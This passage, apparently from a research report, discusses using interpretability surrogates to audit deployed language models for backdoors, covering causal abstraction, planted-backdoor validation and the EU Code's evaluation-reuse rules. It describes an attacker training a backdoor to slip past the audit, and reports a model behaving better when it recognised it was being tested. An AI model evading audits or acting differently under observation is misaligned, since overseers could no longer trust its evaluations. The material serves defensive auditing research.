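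Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement with r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.168. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are closely related, agreed most, at 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions.

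#### Separating the two answers

The gap between prediction and attribution depends heavily on which questions go into the comparison.

| Questions | Prediction (median r²) | Attribution (median r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

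If two models give most true statements log-odds near 5 and most false ones log-odds near −5, their log-odds will correlate strongly even if the models rank the true statements differently by certainty. Measuring the correlation separately for true and false statements removes the effect of the gap between the two groups. This makes little difference for attributions, because each one compares a question with an edited version of itself, so the gap cancels out.

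The last two rows need more caution because they keep only questions on which both models' log-odds have the correct sign, and this narrower range tends to lower the correlation between predictions. The reversal shows that a high overall figure can come mostly from agreement on which answer is right, but not that models agree better on reasons than on answers. Refusal comparisons could be misleading in the same way, since two models might agree on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests but disagree on most borderline ones.

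#### Attention patterns

Internal similarities can be even less informative. The average attention each sentence received was similar across the five open models whose internals the researchers examined, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention pattern predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected another model's answer, with a median r² of 0.002 between attention and attributions.

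Some simple geometry helps to explain how models can look similar inside and still disagree. The log-odds equal z · v, where z is the model's final vector after normalization and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, its attribution is

Δz · v = |Δz| |v| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between Δz and v. The open models largely agreed on the size of Δz (0.843) but not on the cosine (0.201). Deleting a sentence disturbed them by similar amounts, but it often moved their answers differently.

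#### When a surrogate's explanation is useful

An auditor may be able to tell which explanations are more likely to transfer between models. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen's most important sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap. On the other questions, the two models' sentences matched 47% of the time. Ranking questions by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help.

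The study covers tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show whether models refuse requests for the same reasons.

### Mapping features between models

Findings about internal features can transfer between separately trained models if researchers first learn how to translate between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They took a smaller and a larger model from the same family, ran both on the same text, and fitted a map from a layer of one to a layer of the other:

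h_B ≈ h_A P + b.

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. A second map went in the opposite direction, and training encouraged each map to undo the other.

The researchers tested a map by starting a forward pass in one model and finishing it in the other, as Gao and colleagues did with their bridges. Starting in GPT-2 Small and finishing in GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 Small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 Medium alone. The larger model's later layers could evidently use the translated activations, but they could not make up for what the smaller model had not computed.

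The maps also made it possible to transfer probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. On average across eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied without retraining to translated activations from Pythia-160M worked about as well as one trained directly on the larger model.

Interventions transferred less reliably. Chen, Merullo and colleagues took vectors that make a model reply in a particular language and moved them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one made for the receiving model, but for others it hardly worked. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

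How well a feature transferred also depended on its type. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, usually transferred fairly well, while those that respond to meaning, such as a mention of food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One GPT-2 feature that made an attention head less active had the same effect in the larger model, but it also made other attention there more active.

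These results are compatible with the disagreements that Chlenski and colleagues found. Suppose that a matrix A translates the first model's final vector z₁ into the second's, so that z₂ ≈ Az₁. The second model's log-odds are then

z₂ · v₂ ≈ z₁ · (Aᵀv₂).

The two models give matching attributions if Aᵀv₂ points in the same direction as v₁, but a good translation doesn't guarantee this. For example, both models might represent whether a request mentions a weapon and whether it asks for instructions. If one bases its refusals on the first feature and the other on the second, probes for both features could transfer perfectly while the models refuse different requests.

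Chen, Merullo and colleagues studied only pairs of models with the same tokenizer and similar training. Fitting a map requires activations from both models, which an outside auditor can't obtain from a closed model. An auditor with access to the deployed model's activations could fit a map from the version without Swish, but would still have to test whether the deployed model uses the concept.

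## Checking a surrogate's finding on the deployed model

An auditor can repeat tests of particular prompts, interventions or monitors directly on the deployed model. Claims about mechanisms or the absence of a backdoor are harder to check because no single run of the deployed model can settle them.

### Why matching outputs are not enough

Networks can give the same answers by different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They devised six methods by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The answers alone would rarely reveal whether a network sorted or counted.

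*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar argument about a tool that describes activations in English. A natural language autoencoder uses two adapted copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original activation.

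Suppose a description contains two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. A good score therefore shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

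Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness when researchers judge replacement models by their outputs. The usual reply is that researchers also test the resulting explanations on the original model. In one example Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph from a replacement model showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced this answer.

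Šekrst and Geld accept this as the best available standard, but point out that the features still come from the replacement model. Joshi and colleagues add that the experiment shows that changing the feature is enough to change the answer, but not that the original model needs the feature or has no other way to produce "Austin". They therefore recommend both restoring a component in a disrupted run and disrupting it in a normal one.

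Even careful work on the original network can leave the mechanism uncertain. Barez and colleagues describe networks that had learned a task from algebra. One team published an explanation of how the networks solved it, another argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise standard for when two computations share a mechanism. A simpler model is an abstraction of a network if changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the matching part of the other. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires this to hold for every input and every intervention.

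Researchers test a surrogate's finding on the deployed model with interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. They run a model on a "base" input, but replace one internal value with the value it takes on a different "source" input.

For example, suppose the surrogate and the deployed model each refuse a request only if it asks for instructions, involves a weapon and names a target. The surrogate first computes whether the request asks for weapon instructions, then checks whether it names a target. The deployed model first computes whether the request involves a weapon and names a target, then checks whether it asks for instructions. The two make the same decision for all eight combinations of the three properties.

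An auditor wants to know whether the two intermediate values play the same role. The base request involves a weapon and a target but doesn't ask for instructions. The source request asks for weapon instructions but doesn't name a target.

| | Surrogate | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Base request | Complies | Complies |
| Source request | Complies | Complies |
| Intermediate value on the source request | Yes | No |
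| Base request with that value copied in | Refuses | Complies |

The copied value has different effects, so the surrogate's intermediate step doesn't correspond to the deployed model's, although their decisions always match.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a graded version of this test, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which both computations give the same output. In the example, the outputs match for 52 of the 64 possible pairs of base and source requests, or 81%. But neither computation refuses in 50 of those 52 pairs. Of the 14 pairs where at least one refuses, both refuse in only two. An auditor should therefore look separately at the interventions that produce a refusal.

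#### Choosing which parts to match

In a real network, many units may jointly represent one value. Researchers can apply a reversible transformation that gathers the value into a few coordinates, swap those coordinates and then reverse the transformation. The result depends on which transformations they allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. Their experiments confirmed the problem in language models whose weights were still random. These models could not work out which of two people a sentence referred to, but interchange intervention accuracy on that task still reached 100% with a flexible enough transformation.

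Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem but can miss information that a network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

The auditor's surrogate has the same weights as the deployed model, so every unit has an obvious counterpart, and the auditor can fix the matching before running any tests. If interventions on matched units have the same effects, the agreement can't come from a flexible transformation. Different effects would be harder to interpret, because removing Swish might have changed the mechanism or only the scale of the values.

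Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks' mechanisms without first describing them. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then measure how well a linear map can translate between the networks' activations. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two networks probably use the same mechanism. The score is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the networks are easy to tell apart.

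The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a language task, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two model families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But making the variants requires knowing which components matter, so to compare refusals, an auditor would first have to find the components responsible for refusal in both the surrogate and the deployed model.

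### What an absence claim needs

Even if the version without Swish has no backdoor, we can conclude that the deployed model has none only if we also assume that every backdoor in the deployed model has a counterpart in the surrogate.

This premise is false for some networks, as the one-number layer showed, so the auditor would have to establish it for the model under study. One way would be to prove a small limit on how much the two computations can differ on any input, but no useful limit is available when someone deletes Swish.

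A weaker premise, that most backdoors survive, would still make a clean search informative. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have a backdoor, that 80% of backdoors survive the removal of Swish, and that the search finds 75% of those that survive. The search then catches 60% of all backdoors. If the auditor can rule out false alarms by testing them on the deployed model, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 4.3%:

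(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.043.

If only 20% of backdoors survive, the same search catches 15%, and the probability falls only to about 8.6%.

The auditor can estimate these rates by planting known backdoors in copies of the deployed model, removing Swish from each copy, and running the same search. If the search finds all 29 of 29 planted backdoors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than about 10% of backdoors of that kind.

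But real backdoors may differ from planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that the success of interpretability tools depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. An attacker who knew about the audit could also train a backdoor to work only through the part of the gated layer's output that disappears with Swish. The estimated detection rate would then be a poor guide to whether the audit would catch that backdoor.

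The search is also unlikely to cover everything. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation, so a deception circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers say what they examined, for instance that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. For a surrogate, the auditor should also name the forward pass, writing "We found no backdoor in the version without Swish" instead of "The model has no backdoor", which would overstate the finding.

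### Causal guarantees or practical success

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a claim about a model's internals needs. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state exactly which causal quantity they claim to measure and show that it is identifiable, meaning that the evidence can rule out other values of that quantity.

If activations in one layer predict refusal, that layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal. Prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the layer causes the refusal.

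Joshi and colleagues' best argument is that methods without an identifiability result can fail unexpectedly. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors and probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs. With an identifiability result, users can see which assumptions a finding depends on and check whether they still hold. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported.

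Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends a different standard, which is to judge methods by whether they succeed on practical tasks. The company's interpretability team adopted this standard after moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The tasks are called "proxy tasks" because they stand in for a larger goal that researchers cannot yet test directly.

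The team's argument draws on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It was unclear what reducing the error without eliminating it meant for anyone using them. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

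The team also describes a success that didn't require full understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

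Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. They consider this itself a requirement for identifiability. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that a lie detector that recognizes only explicit plans to lie could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways a task could mislead, and to include tasks that test understanding directly, such as asking researchers to find a hidden goal that others have trained into a model.

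Joshi and colleagues also concede that practical success may be enough for exploration, and that guarantees about what would have happened in a particular case are exceptionally difficult to obtain. They think different uses need different guarantees. Steering may only require finding the right group of directions, while editing a single fact may require isolating one direction from the rest.

The practical standard is enough for a surrogate when an auditor can measure the result on the deployed model. Nettasinghe and Joseph computed steering plans from a small linear model, and the plans worked in the full network, which was good evidence for using them under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger when a claim extends to untested conditions.

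A claim that something is absent is hard to support under either standard. An auditor can't include an unknown trigger in a practical task. Identifiability also depends on variation in the data. Joshi and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic unless they see one change while the other stays the same. If a trigger never appears in the auditor's data, the auditor can't learn from that data what the trigger does.

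### Testing the no-backdoor claim

The auditor can still collect evidence for or against the claim that the deployed model has no backdoor.

| Test | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Try suspicious phrases from the surrogate on the deployed model | No phrase causes harmful behaviour | One does, which refutes the claim |
| Search the deployed model for triggers | The search finds none | It finds one, which refutes the claim |
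| Plant backdoors in copies, remove Swish and search | The search finds nearly all of them | It misses many, so the clean result means little |
| Look for prompts on which the two computations disagree | A determined search finds few | The deployed model complies with harmful requests that the surrogate refuses |
| Swap matched internal values in both computations | The effects match, including for refusals | The effects differ |

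Only a trigger that works on the deployed model refutes the claim that the model has no backdoors. The other unfavourable results weaken the claim by showing that the surrogate is a poor guide to the deployed model. For example, if the search misses half of the planted backdoors, the deployed model may still be free of backdoors, but the auditor has less reason to think so.

None of the favourable results proves the claim, but some support it much more than others. Trying the suspicious phrases checks only those phrases. Finding nearly all the planted backdoors is stronger evidence because it tests the whole process, from removing Swish to finding a trigger. This evidence is more convincing if someone else planted the backdoors and did not tell the auditor what they were.

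A direct search of the deployed model avoids the transfer problem, so a surrogate is worthwhile only if it reveals backdoors that a direct search would miss or greatly reduces the compute needed. The auditor can check this by running both searches on the copies with planted backdoors. If the direct search finds 20 of 30 backdoors and the surrogate reveals six others, using both would catch 26.

Šekrst and Geld propose conditions for accepting machine-written explanations, and these conditions also suit this audit. The explanation should be open to a check that could prove it wrong, it should come with the tool's known error rate, and the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake could do. Under these conditions, an auditor could use a surrogate that has had little validation to decide where to look next, but should not rely on it alone to approve a model for high-stakes work.

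### Deploying the surrogate

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by deploying the surrogate itself, as Riggs suggests for small bilinear networks.

Some surrogates are much less efficient than others. TinyLlama with its Swish activation removed predicted text almost as well as comparable ordinary models, as did Riggs's 500-million-parameter bilinear models. Weight-sparse models, however, need at least 100 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

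Google DeepMind's team saw some progress on inherently interpretable models in 2025, but no signs that they would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. That seems a fair assessment of weight-sparse models. The results for bilinear models are more encouraging, but they come from models with at most about a billion parameters and measure only how well the models predict text. A developer would also need to know how much worse a bilinear model performs on difficult tasks.

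Deploying the surrogate doesn't remove the need for safety tests. Fine-tuning a model to work without Swish changes its weights and could weaken refusals. The auditor's search could also have missed a backdoor in the surrogate. And if the operator rounds the surrogate's KV cache or skips some layers, users' requests will again go through a computation the auditor hasn't studied.

### Training the two computations to agree

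Another option is to keep the deployed model and train the surrogate to match it more closely. Interchange intervention training, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), goes further than distillation by training a model both to give the right outputs and to respond correctly when someone changes its internal values.

In the earlier example, distillation would have nothing to correct, because the surrogate and the deployed model make the same decision on every request. But after the auditor copies in the intermediate value from the source request, the surrogate refuses and the deployed model complies. Interchange intervention training would treat this mismatch as an error and adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce it.

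*CAuSE* (2025) says that this training guarantees that intervening on matching parts of the two models has similar effects. This overstates what training achieves in practice. Training can reduce errors on the inputs and interventions it samples, but the surrogate may never learn to respond to a trigger that is absent from those inputs. The auditor would therefore still need to test the surrogate on planted backdoors that were not part of its training.

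A developer could instead train the deployed model to match the surrogate. This might make the deployed model easier to analyse, but it would change that model's weights, so earlier safety results might no longer hold. The developer could also train one set of weights to be safe under several forward passes, as SafeBridge did for different numbers of loops. Nobody has reported the same experiment for models with and without Swish.

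### When official rules allow developers to reuse evaluations

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets rules for when evidence about one model can reduce the testing that another needs. Companies can choose to follow the Code to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The lead drafters assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

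*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, lets a company compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

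The other model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
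- There are no known differences in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that meets the conditions does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the safety report update it would otherwise have to give the EU's AI Office every six months.

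These rules would rarely help the auditor, because they let conclusions carry over only to a model that is no more capable than the one tested. Removing Swish would probably make the surrogate less capable than the deployed model, so the deployed model would fail this condition. The auditor would therefore still have to test the deployed model, even if the surrogate's result were clean.

A quantized copy is a more likely candidate, because its capability scores are usually similar to or lower than the original's. But Kadadekar found copies that kept their quality while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Such a copy could pass the capability tests, so the company would have to use the condition about known differences to catch the problem. If it had not tested refusals, it might not know of the difference, although published findings like Kadadekar's could give it reasonable grounds to expect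 one.

The Code says that a model can have several versions. Its examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, not different number formats or serving software. But it also says that risk assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when a model runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. This principle could cover a rounded cache or fewer loops.

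Companies must also update their safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. One of the Code's examples is a model whose capabilities or tendencies change materially when it uses more computation to answer. Companies usually use cache rounding and layer skipping to save resources, but either could require an update if it made the model much more likely to help with dangerous requests. A company that makes such a change deliberately must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model.
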